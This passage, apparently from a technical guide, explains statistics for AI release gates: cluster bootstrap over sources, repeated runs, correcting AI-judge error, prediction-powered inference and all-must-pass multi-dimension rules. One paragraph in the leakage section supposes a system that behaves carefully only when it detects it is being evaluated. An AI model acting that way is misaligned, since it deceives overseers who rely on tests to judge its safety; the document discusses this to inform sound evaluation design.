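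*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) reports a test with the same structure as the running example. The model answered five questions about each of 400 cases, such as invoices and security incidents, and agreed with the reference answers on 76.7% of the 2,000 decisions. Nandakishore resampled whole cases, keeping each case's five decisions together. The published results include a case identifier for every decision. A gate's audit file needs these identifiers too, because recomputing a clustered bound requires knowing which items belong together.

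Clustering sometimes matters less. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared four models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals from 200 contexts. Resampling contexts instead of pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the models' ranking.

The cluster bootstrap also has the weaknesses of the ordinary bootstrap. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports five coding-agent runs on each of 25 proposed code changes and warns that the cluster interval shrinks to a point when every run succeeds. The exact lower bound for 125 independent successes would be 0.976, but if the five runs on each change always agree, only 25 successes are independent and the bound falls to 0.887.

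Anglin's remedy is again the pseudo-count bootstrap, this time with an imaginary person who contributes one right and one wrong answer. Coverage was close to 95% with about three texts per person, but only 91.7% with about 30 texts from each of 20 people. It rose to 94.7% with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then texts within each person. With 30 texts per person, an interval that treated all the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time.

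### Several runs of the same item

Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, evaluators often ask it several times. The repeated answers form a cluster and are usually highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one test, ten ratings of an item by the same model provided only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

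Suppose a system gets 84 of 100 items right, and four more runs give exactly the same results. With 100 items, the normal formula gives a lower bound of 0.78, so the system fails. If the evaluator pools all five runs as 420 right answers out of 500, the bound is 0.81 and the system passes, although the extra runs added no information about other items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the same limiting case to show that pooling reruns makes p-values unreliable.

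Both that paper and Miller recommend first averaging the runs of each item, which gives it a partial-credit score such as 0.6 for three right answers out of five, and then resampling the items. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which ran coding agents three times under each of two conditions on 200 pairs of tasks, keeps each pair and all its runs together. If several items come from the same document, the evaluator should average the runs and then resample documents.

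In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how pooling repeated runs affects confidence intervals, using 99 programming problems that 16 models each attempted five times. The intraclass correlation between runs was 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. Pooling each model's 495 runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% intervals contained the true score only 60% to 72% of the time. Coverage was 93.5% to 94.8% when they resampled problems with their runs attached, and 94.9% to 95.6% when they also resampled the runs within each problem. The second resampling counts the randomness of the runs twice, but it widened the intervals by at most 4.8%, which roughly made up for the percentile method's intervals being slightly too narrow.

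If the claim concerns only those 99 problems, the pooled interval is too wide rather than too narrow. It is about twice as wide as necessary because pooling counts stable differences in difficulty as chance variation.

Some papers still treat each run as a separate observation. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked a model each medical question five times and resampled (question, run) pairs, assuming the pairs are exchangeable. For one version of the prompt, they report 51.3% accuracy on 949 questions, plus or minus 1.6 points. The margin for new questions would be about 3.2 points if the five runs always agreed, and about 2.8 with the median correlation that Zhou and colleagues found. The true margin may be smaller, since Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary more than the 0.3 used in the programming study.

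Repeated runs help, but only up to a limit. Miller calculates that asking each question four times halves the variance of the score if the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Under the same assumption, no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of the variance. Zhou and colleagues measured a much smaller gain. On average, about 80% of their problems were either solved in all five runs or failed in all five, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. For a pass/fail gate, the money is usually better spent on new items than on repeated runs.

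### When too few sources remain

The cluster bootstrap compares the sources in the test set to estimate how much sources differ. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how the method performs with few sources.

One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. Qiu had a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer 20 variants from each of 250 templates. He then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty levels fixed but taking the problems from fewer and fewer templates. For each draw, he checked whether a 95% interval contained the whole pool's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right.

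| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the real spread of the scores more than tripled. About three-quarters of the variance in success lay between templates, so ten variants of one template added little information. The template bootstrap did much better, but its coverage was still well below 95% with ten templates. Those ten were split among three difficulty levels, with only three or four in each.

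The second experiment used the published results of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. Each test had 40 tasks. Repositories differ much less than templates, with a median correlation of 0.034, and the ordinary interval's coverage fell only from 0.95 when the tasks were chosen at random to 0.83 when they all came from one repository. The repository bootstrap did worse, with coverage of 0.91 for eight repositories, 0.82 for four, 0.53 for two and 0.00 for one.

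With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks and gives the same score, so the interval is a single point. With two repositories, a quarter of the resamples contain only the weaker one, a quarter contain only the stronger one, and half contain both, so the interval runs from the weaker repository's score to the stronger one's. If a repository is equally likely to score above or below the system's overall score, the two fall on opposite sides of it half the time, and the interval then contains it. This is close to the 0.53 that Qiu measured. Both score above it a quarter of the time, so a gate with a nominal 5% error rate would have an actual rate of about 25%.

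A bootstrap over three units is hardly better. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that three observations have only ten distinct resamples, so a 95% interval is the range of the data. The paper reports standard deviations instead.

### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

A test with one repository contains no evidence about differences between repositories, but earlier evaluations may. Qiu estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). On GSM-Symbolic, the estimate from 15 other questions was ρ = 0.74. For ten templates with ten variants each, the correction multiplied the standard error by 2.77, from 3.4 to 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. Coverage on the tests with fewer templates returned to between 0.93 and 0.98.

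On SWE-bench Verified, a correlation estimated from the freely available public results of ten randomly chosen systems restored coverage for the other 119 to 0.94 or 0.95, even with a single repository. Using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten.

The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which 15 questions Qiu used. Using 24 questions raised coverage only to 0.88 and 0.82. Qiu suggests that the earlier data were too sparse for such a score, or that the simple formula leaves out parts of the sampling design that matter more for it, but he could not determine which explanation was right. He advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

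The earlier data must also not share source questions with the test. Qiu's first analysis separated templates but overlooked that an easy and a hard template could come from the same original question. Fixing this barely changed the pass@1 results but lowered pass@16 coverage from 0.80 to 0.76 with ten templates.

A borrowed correlation is specific to the system and test it was estimated from. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so a value from earlier systems suits a typical new system but not necessarily the one being tested. GSM-Symbolic involved only one model, so it provides no evidence that ρ carries over from one model to another. A cautious organisation would take a value from the high end of its earlier results, fix it before the test and later compare it with the estimate from the new system.

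In the running example of ten documents with ten questions each, suppose earlier systems gave ρ = 0.3. The standard error is then 0.034 × √3.7 ≈ 0.065, which gives the earlier bound of 0.76 without relying on ten documents to estimate how much documents differ.

### Choosing the unit to resample

The evaluator should resample the unit over which the claim is meant to generalise. To estimate how the system will handle new loan files, the evaluator should resample files. If the system will answer questions about the same 20 policy documents throughout its use, the evaluator should keep all 20 and resample questions within each, because the documents are not a sample from a larger set. Anglin makes the same distinction for text classifiers, where the person is the right unit if the classifier will be used on text from new people.

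Items can also be nested at several levels, such as questions within patient records within hospitals. A claim about new patients at the same hospitals requires resampling patients within each hospital, while a claim about new hospitals requires resampling hospitals. If the test covers only two hospitals, the bootstrap cannot support a claim about new ones. The organisation can then limit approval to those two, add hospitals or use a correlation from earlier evaluations.

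The correction is necessary when the evaluator picks people or documents first and then takes several items from each. Anglin also simulated drawing 1,200 texts directly at random from all the texts in a population. Many people contributed more than one text, yet ordinary intervals had roughly 95% coverage whatever the correlation, because drawing one text did not make another text by the same person more likely to be drawn.

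Some groupings of test items don't need cluster resampling. Qiu divided a set of 500 mathematics problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty and treated each combination as a cluster. When the combinations changed from test to test, ordinary intervals had a coverage of 0.58, and the design effect correction raised it to 0.95. But when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, ordinary intervals had a coverage of 0.99 with no correction. An evaluator who can fix the mix in advance should do so, keep it fixed in every resample, and use cluster resampling only for sources that would differ in a new test.

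## Errors that resampling does not measure

Resampling estimates how much a score would change if the evaluator drew other items from the same source and graded them the same way. It does not measure errors that arise when the grader is wrong or when the source differs from the cases the system will handle in use. These errors shift every resample in the same direction, so they move the bound without widening the gap between the bound and the score. A larger test or a higher confidence level doesn't remove them.

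### An AI judge that passes bad answers

In many evaluations, a second language model, the AI judge, grades the answers because experts are slow and expensive. Suppose a judge grades the running example and passes 98% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If 81 of the 100 answers are good, the judge passes about 79 of them and about 8 of the 19 bad ones. The reported score is 0.87, while the true rate of good answers is about 0.81.

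Let p be the share of answers that the judge passes, a the share of good answers it passes and b the share of bad answers it passes. If θ is the true score, then p = aθ + b(1 − θ), which gives

θ = (p − b) / (a − b).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Here it gives a corrected score of 0.47/0.58, or 0.81. It lowers the normal-formula 95% bound from 0.815 to 0.715 and the exact bound from 0.801 to 0.69. Dividing by 0.58 widens the gap between score and bound by about 70%.

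This judge would pass 86.4% of the answers of a system whose true score is exactly 0.80. If the gate requires 87 passes out of 100 without correcting for judge error, that system passes about half the time, compared with 4.7% under an error-free judge. A system at 0.75 passes about 21% of the time, compared with 0.2%. With 10,000 judged answers and an observed score of 0.87, even a 99.9% lower bound on the raw score would be 0.86, well above the true score of 0.81.

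Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge raises low scores and lowers high ones. The two effects cancel at a true score of b/(1 − a + b). For this judge that is 0.95, so it overstates the score of every system below 0.95. The paper also simulates a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. With 1,000 test answers, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true score.

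Published evaluations often report sampling error and judge error separately. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test of clinical question answering, reports that GPT-5.2 scored 81.1% on 639 questions when it could consult retrieved reports, with a bootstrap interval of 78.1% to 84.2%. It gives a separate interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for the judge's agreement with experts. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, the score would be off by 3 to 14 points, which is at least as much as the roughly 3 points the bootstrap interval allows on either side.

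### Counting uncertainty about the judge

In practice nobody knows a and b. The evaluator estimates them from a calibration set, answers that both a human and the judge have graded. Lee and colleagues combine the errors from both sources:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀ ) / (a − b),

where n is the number of judged test answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration set. Suppose humans grade 100 separate answers and find 81 good and 19 bad. The judge passes 79 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. The corrected score for the running example is again 0.81, but the 95% bound falls to 0.68.

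The denominator a − b is Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, treats J as a check to make before trusting any corrected score, because the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. The open-source tool *CIGate*, which blocks software updates when answer quality drops, gives no verdict if J is zero or negative, or if the corrected interval is too wide.

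Reusing a calibration set from an earlier system is risky because the judge's error rates can differ on the new one. Fiedler had the same judge, Mistral Large, grade biology answers from two models. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using a shared calibration led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. A gate on a single system can also be wrong for this reason. If the judge passed 40% of the old system's bad answers but passes 50% of the new system's, an observed score of 0.87 corresponds to a true score of 0.77, while the old calibration would give 0.81.

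Another option is to correct the threshold instead of the score. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the permitted failure rate into the rate at which the judge should flag answers, then tighten it for uncertainty about the judge. With the 100 human-graded answers above and 1,000 judged ones, a true threshold of 0.80 becomes a requirement that the judge pass at least 91.2%. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, every practical method they tried had less power than an ideal test that used the judge's true error rates.

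### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses human labels only to learn about the judge. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the same test, they are also direct evidence about the system. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, uses them in both ways. It starts with the judge's average on the answers without human labels and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones:

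θ̂ = (judge's score on N unlabelled answers) − (judge's score − human score, on n labelled answers).

The estimate's standard error is √(σ²_d/n + σ²_j/N), where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between judge and human on one answer, and σ²_j is the variance of the judge's scores. A good judge rarely differs from humans, so σ²_d is small.

Extend the running example to 1,000 judged answers, of which the judge passes 870, and add the 100 labelled answers. The judge passes 87 of these and the humans 81, so the correction is six points and the estimate is 0.81. The normal formula then gives these 95% bounds:

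| Method | Estimate | Lower bound | Verdict at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.87 | 0.85 | pass |
| Correction with a and b | 0.81 | 0.73 | fail |
| Human labels alone | 0.81 | 0.75 | fail |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.81 | 0.76 | fail |

The correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge, which is not unusual. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven current judges gave lower variance than the same number of human labels on Chatbot Arena comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Prediction-powered inference gets a little more out of the labels, and here it gives 100 human labels the precision of about 143.

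Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance in large samples is always smaller than that of the correction formula. *PPI++* (2023) improves it further by weighting the judge's scores by how useful they are, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and the judge in the example reaches 0.42.

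The advantage depends on how the labelled answers were chosen. Lee and colleagues recommend adding extra bad answers to a calibration set to measure b precisely, and for this judge their rule gives about 40 bad answers and 60 good ones. The judge would pass about 75 of those 100, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 15 points instead of 6 and estimate the system's score as 0.72. The correction formula still gives 0.81, because a and b don't depend on the mix. For a gate, the simplest safe arrangement is to have humans grade a random subset of the test answers and use prediction-powered inference.

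### Resampling the human labels too

A bootstrap of the judge's scores alone treats the six-point correction as exact. In the example this would give a bound of 0.79 instead of 0.76. Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, resamples both groups:

1. Draw 100 answers with replacement from the 100 labelled ones, keeping each answer's human and judge scores together.
2. Draw 1,000 answers with replacement from the 1,000 unlabelled ones.
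3. Subtract the judge's average error in the first resample from the judge's score in the second.
4. Repeat many times, sort the results and read off the α quantile.

The same method works for F1 and other scores without a convenient formula. When Zrnic instead treated machine predictions as real data to estimate the correlation between age and income, the intervals were very narrow and never contained the true value. Fiedler uses a similar bootstrap for the correction formula, resampling calibration and test items separately and recomputing a and b each time. If the answers come in clusters, the bootstrap should resample whole clusters of both calibration and test items.

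Like other bootstraps, this one cannot account for errors missing from the sample. If a judge disagrees with humans on 10% of answers, a sample of 20 labelled answers has about a 12% chance of containing no disagreements. Every resample then has a correction of zero, and the bound is computed as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo's software therefore applies its 15-item minimum to the human labels as well.

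Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction because the judge and humans agree closely. In simulations that compared systems on five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect", at 0.80 to 0.90 on the usual scales. These methods all treat the human label as the truth, so if the experts are too lenient, the corrected bound will be too lenient as well.

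### A fixed benchmark and the questions it stands for

Even with perfect grading, a bound applies to a particular population of questions. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and compares three ways of estimating them. According to NIST's summary, the comparison uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

The simple average uses the ordinary standard error. The resulting intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, because the standard error includes differences in question difficulty as random variation even though the questions are fixed. The "regression-free" method also uses averages, but it separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question, and only the variation between runs matters for benchmark accuracy.

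Suppose the system in the running example answers each of its 100 questions five times and averages 0.87, and that 80% of the variance in single answers lies between questions. The 95% lower bound is then 0.86 for benchmark accuracy but 0.82 for generalized accuracy. An organisation that reports 0.86 as its bound on generalized accuracy overstates that bound by four percentage points.

The third method is a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. It requires more assumptions, some of which can be checked. A pass-or-fail test of one system provides little data for these checks, so the regression-free bound is safer unless the organisation has results from many systems on the same questions.

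The model also separates the sources of variation. The AI models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two tasks, answering questions about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more between questions on the table task, while answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task, and new questions would help more on the table task.

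### What finite tests can certify across environments

Generalized accuracy still assumes a single population, but a bank with ten branches or a vendor selling to many hospitals needs a claim about each place. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies how many tests are needed to estimate a system's score to within ε in all m populations of cases, which it calls environments.

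In the worst case, this takes a number of tests proportional to m/ε², no better than testing every environment separately. The proof gives each environment one type of case that occurs nowhere else, so good results in nine environments are no evidence about the tenth. Finding only the score in the worst environment takes just as many tests, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which one is worst.

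The evaluator needs fewer tests when the environments overlap. The evaluator draws cases from one common mix q and weights each result by p(z)/q(z), the ratio of how often case z occurs in the environment of interest to how often it occurs in the mix. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted chance of error and V, the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best common mix fits the environment it fits worst. Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithm is unavoidable and that the dependence on V is also unavoidable under a condition on the overlap.

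Suppose 10% of the items in the running example are complex cases, while a new branch has 30%. The weights are 3 for complex items and about 0.78 for ordinary ones. Their average square is 1.44, so the 100 items provide about as much information about the new branch as 69 items drawn there. If the system gets 90% of ordinary cases and 60% of complex cases right, its true score is 0.87 on the original mix and 0.81 at the new branch.

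This works only if the evaluator knows the mix of cases in the test and at the new branch, and if every kind of case at the new branch also occurs in the test. An organisation usually knows only how often a few recorded features occur, such as loan size or patient age, so it has to assume that the system performs equally well everywhere on cases in the same group.

When the mixes are unknown but similar, total variation distance gives a cruder guarantee. It is the largest difference between two populations in the probability of any set of cases. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the two populations' average scores cannot differ by more than this distance. The distance between the two branches is 0.20, but the score falls by only 0.06 because the system does not fail on every additional complex case.

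Claims that a system never fails are much harder to certify. Suppose a system should add any two whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, which makes 1,048,576 possible questions, but gets 261 neighbouring questions wrong. An evaluator who asks 1,000 questions will miss all of the errors at least 75% of the time, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, for systems that can contain such a block of errors, no practical number of tests can reliably distinguish perfect performance from a limited number of errors unless the evaluator knows something about the system's structure.

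The 261 errors barely affect the average score because they are 0.025% of the questions. A lower bound can therefore support the claim "at least 80% of applications are handled correctly", but black-box testing alone cannot support the claim "the system never recommends a fatal dose".

### Leaked items, changed conditions and test awareness

A system can answer test items correctly from memory if they appeared in its training data. Suppose 30 of the 100 items in the running example had leaked and the system got all of them right, along with 57 of the 70 new ones. The score is still 0.87 and the bounds are unchanged. On the 70 new items alone, the score is 0.81 and the normal bound is 0.74, so the system fails. Adding more leaked items would narrow the interval around a score that is too high. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark score from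 the confidence it deserves as a sign of real ability, and notes that a higher score does not always deserve more confidence.

Conditions also change after launch. Customers ask new questions, policies change and staff use the system in ways the test did not cover. In a comment on draft NIST evaluation guidance, researchers at Princeton describe a growing number of field reports of AI agents performing worse in use than on benchmarks. Their data, from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, are consistent with these reports, although they call the findings preliminary.

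A system may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Statistically, this is the hidden block problem again, except that the failures occur outside the test. Any finite record of good answers is consistent with both a system that is always careful and one that is careful only during evaluations. Neither resampling that record nor adding more items that the system can recognise as tests can distinguish the two.

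### Fresh items, margins and monitoring

The most direct protection against leaked items is to write new ones and keep them away from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets developers cannot access. A smaller organisation can do the same by drawing items from its own files created after the system's training data ended.

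Such items also come from the right population. Ali and colleagues build their evaluations on a firm's own tasks and freeze the whole configuration, including prompts, document retrieval and the role of human reviewers. Any change to the configuration triggers a new evaluation, but a change in the cases does not. They require production monitoring only at the highest of four evaluation levels, and a credit-memo assistant falls into the second, even though its customers and documents can change as much as those of any other system.

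An organisation can add a margin to the threshold to cover a shift between test and live cases that it cannot measure. If it can defend the claim that the two populations differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, requiring a lower bound of 0.85 on the test protects a threshold of 0.80 on live cases. On 100 items, the exact bound then requires 92 right answers instead of 87, and the chance of passing a system with a true score of 0.90 falls from 88% to 32%. Restoring that chance requires a larger test. The margin rests on judgement, and the policy should record it separately from the confidence level, which covers only sampling error.

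Field tests and monitoring replace some of that judgement with data. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how NIST's ARIA programme adds red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and field tests with human users to ordinary model testing. After launch, the organisation can have experts grade a random sample of live cases. These cases are ordinary work, so the system has less opportunity to detect that it is being tested.

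The alarm rule for monitoring should be chosen as carefully as the launch gate. Suppose experts grade 100 live cases a month and raise an alarm only when the 95% upper bound falls below 0.80, which means 72 or fewer right answers. If the true score has dropped to 0.75, they will raise an alarm in only about 28% of months. Under this rule, the system stays in use unless the data show that it is failing, whereas before launch the data had to show that it was good enough. An organisation that wants the same standard after launch has to grade more cases or investigate on weaker evidence.

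## Combining bounds on several dimensions into one verdict

Regulated systems usually have to meet several standards. Suppose the evaluator scores the same 100 answers as right or wrong on five dimensions, each with a threshold of 0.80. The system gets 92 right on clarity, 90 on completeness, 89 on citations, 87 on accuracy and 72 on safety. The organisation needs a rule for combining the five results into one verdict.

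### What an average hides

One option is to average the scores. Here the average is 0.86, so the system passes even though 28 of its 100 answers are unsafe. It also passes on a lower bound for the average, which the evaluator computes by averaging each item's five scores and resampling the items. The 95% bound from the normal formula is about 0.835 if the dimensions are independent and at least 0.805 however strongly they are correlated. The bound accounts for chance in the choice of items, but averaging still lets good marks for clarity make up for bad marks for safety. If the other four dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the average falls below 0.80 only when safety has more than 54% of the total weight.

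Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, describe a real system that drafts reports for defence lawyers in California on racial disparities in sentencing. An AI judge scored 30 reports on nine dimensions, and the average was 0.92, but the system scored only 0.74 on comparing statistical methods and 0.75 on stating the limits of the data. Their release rule therefore sets a floor for each dimension as well as a threshold for the average. A uniform floor of 0.80 would have failed the system on both dimensions. They had not set floors before they saw the scores, and they chose to revise the system instead of releasing it.

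The floors apply to average scores, not to lower bounds. Human reviewers gave the same reports an average of 0.80 on three other dimensions, which just meets a floor of 0.80, but a lower bound based on 30 reports would almost certainly fall below it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns drug companies about the same effect in the summary of its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). It notes that a trial that merges several outcomes into one can look favourable even if the drug worsens an important one.

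Averages are more useful for ranking systems than for passing or failing them. Ali and colleagues rank systems by an index that rescales each metric so that the minimum is 0 and the target is 1, caps it at 3 and takes a weighted average. In the bank pilot, Llama 4 beats Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45 with equal weights. With more weight on citations and unsupported statements, they report that Gemini leads by 2.62 to 2.37. However, the weights they state add up to 1.15, and applying them to the published results gives a near tie, with 2.76 for Llama and 2.75 for Gemini. Ali and colleagues accept trade-offs between metrics when choosing between models, but not when deciding whether a bank may rely on one.

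### Why an all-must-pass rule needs no correction

The alternative is to pass the system only if the lower bound on every dimension reaches that dimension's threshold. This requires five tests, and running several tests usually calls for a stricter alpha. The full FDA guidance includes an example for trials in which success on any one outcome counts as success. If each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is about 7% with three independent outcomes and about 22% with ten.

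An all-must-pass rule does not have this problem. A false pass now means passing a system whose true score is below the threshold on at least one dimension. Call that dimension j. The system can pass the gate only if it passes on every dimension, including j, so

P(pass on every dimension) ≤ P(pass on dimension j) ≤ α.

The first inequality holds because a system that passes on every dimension must pass on j. The second is what the bound on j guarantees. The argument holds however the dimensions are related, even if they overlap or are highly correlated. With a valid 95% bound on each dimension, the gate has a false-pass rate of at most 5% for any number of dimensions.

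Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980) proposed it for judging products in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, though he believed someone must have described it before. In his example, upholstery fabric had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and fire resistance. A joint model of all nine measurements would be very hard to justify, because some are averages, others are pass rates, and many are probably correlated, but each is easy to test separately.

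Berger also showed that the false-pass rate reaches alpha in the worst case, when a product only just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the running example, a system with a true safety score of exactly 0.80 and perfect scores elsewhere passes 4.7% of the time, the same as on a gate for safety alone. The test has since become important in drug regulation. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies it to generic drugs, whose makers must show that the body absorbs neither much more nor much less of the drug than it does from the original.

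The proof assumes that each bound has its stated coverage. On 100 items, the percentile bootstrap has an 8% chance of passing a system that is exactly at the threshold, so a gate that requires every dimension to pass has a false-pass rate of up to 8% when built from these bounds.

### The argument for a looser alpha

A system that is bad on several dimensions passes much less often than α. With two independent tests and two true null hypotheses, the chance of passing both is α² (*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, 2021). In *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*, Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) object to the FDA's advice to keep the usual α for each outcome when a drug has to succeed on all of them, because two independent tests at 2.5% give a joint rate of only 0.0625%. They suggest a level of √0.025, or about 16%, for each test, which gives a joint rate of 2.5%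 and much more power.

This works only if the drug fails on both outcomes. In the running example, two dimensions at a 5% joint rate would each get an alpha of √0.05, or 22%, and the number of right answers needed would fall from 87 to 84. A system with perfect accuracy and a true safety score of exactly 0.80 would then pass 19% of the time. The gate most needs to catch systems that are strong on one dimension and weak on another, so the FDA's position suits AI systems better.

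### What the rule costs good systems

The price of an all-must-pass rule is power. If a system has an 80% chance of passing on each of five independent dimensions, its chance of passing on all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The table shows the effect for a system with a true score of 0.87 on every dimension, against thresholds of 0.80 and with an alpha of 5%:

| Dimensions | Chance of passing all, at 80% power each | Power needed on each for 80% overall | Items needed |
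|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 180 |
| 2 | 64% | 89% | 240 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 310 |
| 8 | 17% | 97% | 350 |

With five dimensions, the test needs about 70% more items than with one, if the evaluator can score every item on all five. On the 100-item test, a system at 0.87 has a 57% chance of passing on each dimension and a 6% chance of passing on all five.

The table assumes that the dimensions are independent. If the scores always rise and fall together, the joint power stays at 80%. An organisation that does not know the correlation can divide the permitted false-fail rate by the number of dimensions. With five dimensions and a permitted rate of 20%, each test needs 96% power, which guarantees at least 80% overall whatever the correlation. The lemmas in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) show that, in general, all-or-none testing requires adjusting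 the false-fail rate but not the false-pass rate.

Most of the reduction in a system's chance of passing comes from dimensions close to their thresholds. A system with a true score of 0.95 on four dimensions and 0.87 on the fifth still passes about 57% of the time on 100 items. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their all-must-pass gate rejects more systems as the number of metrics grows, and they advise gating only metrics that correspond to a material harm. The other metrics can stay in the report without affecting the verdict.

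This rule usually requires extra items. *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (2019) compares it with rules that require success on one chosen outcome, on any outcome or on a weighted combination. Of the four, this rule typically needs the largest sample.

### When separate claims need a correction

The proof covers only the claim that the system is good enough on every dimension. A vendor may instead want to advertise each dimension the system passed. If a system's true score is exactly 0.80 on each of five independent dimensions, it has about a 21% chance of reaching 87 right answers on at least one, and the vendor would then be advertising a quality the system doesn't have.

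The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. As *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains, it keeps the chance of any false claim at alpha without assuming independence. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/5, the second with α/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. For the five scores above:

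| Dimension | Right answers | p-value | Holm's limit | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 92 | 0.1% | 1% | yes |
| Completeness | 90 | 0.6% | 1.25% | yes |
| Citations | 89 | 1.3% | 1.67% | yes |
| Accuracy | 87 | 4.7% | 2.5% | no |
| Safety | 72 | 98% | – | no |

Bonferroni would compare every p-value with 1% and allow only the first two claims.

Some statisticians think this correction is often unnecessary. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that it is needed for a claim that any one of several tests could support, but that a single test of a single hypothesis keeps its own error rate however many other tests the researcher runs. A hospital that decided beforehand to look only at accuracy faces a 4.7% risk. But if a vendor's brochure lists only the successful dimensions, customers see a selection of the results, and the vendor should correct for it.

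### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A three-way gate uses both ends of the interval to distinguish strong evidence of a fault from too little evidence. With one-sided 95% bounds at each end, a threshold of 0.80 and 100 items, a dimension passes with 87 or more correct answers, fails with 72 or fewer and is inconclusive in between. With 1,000 items, the inconclusive range narrows to roughly 78% to 82% correct.

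The system passes if every dimension passes and fails if any dimension fails. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. The example system therefore fails because it fails on safety. If it had answered 80 safety questions correctly instead of 72, its verdict would be inconclusive.

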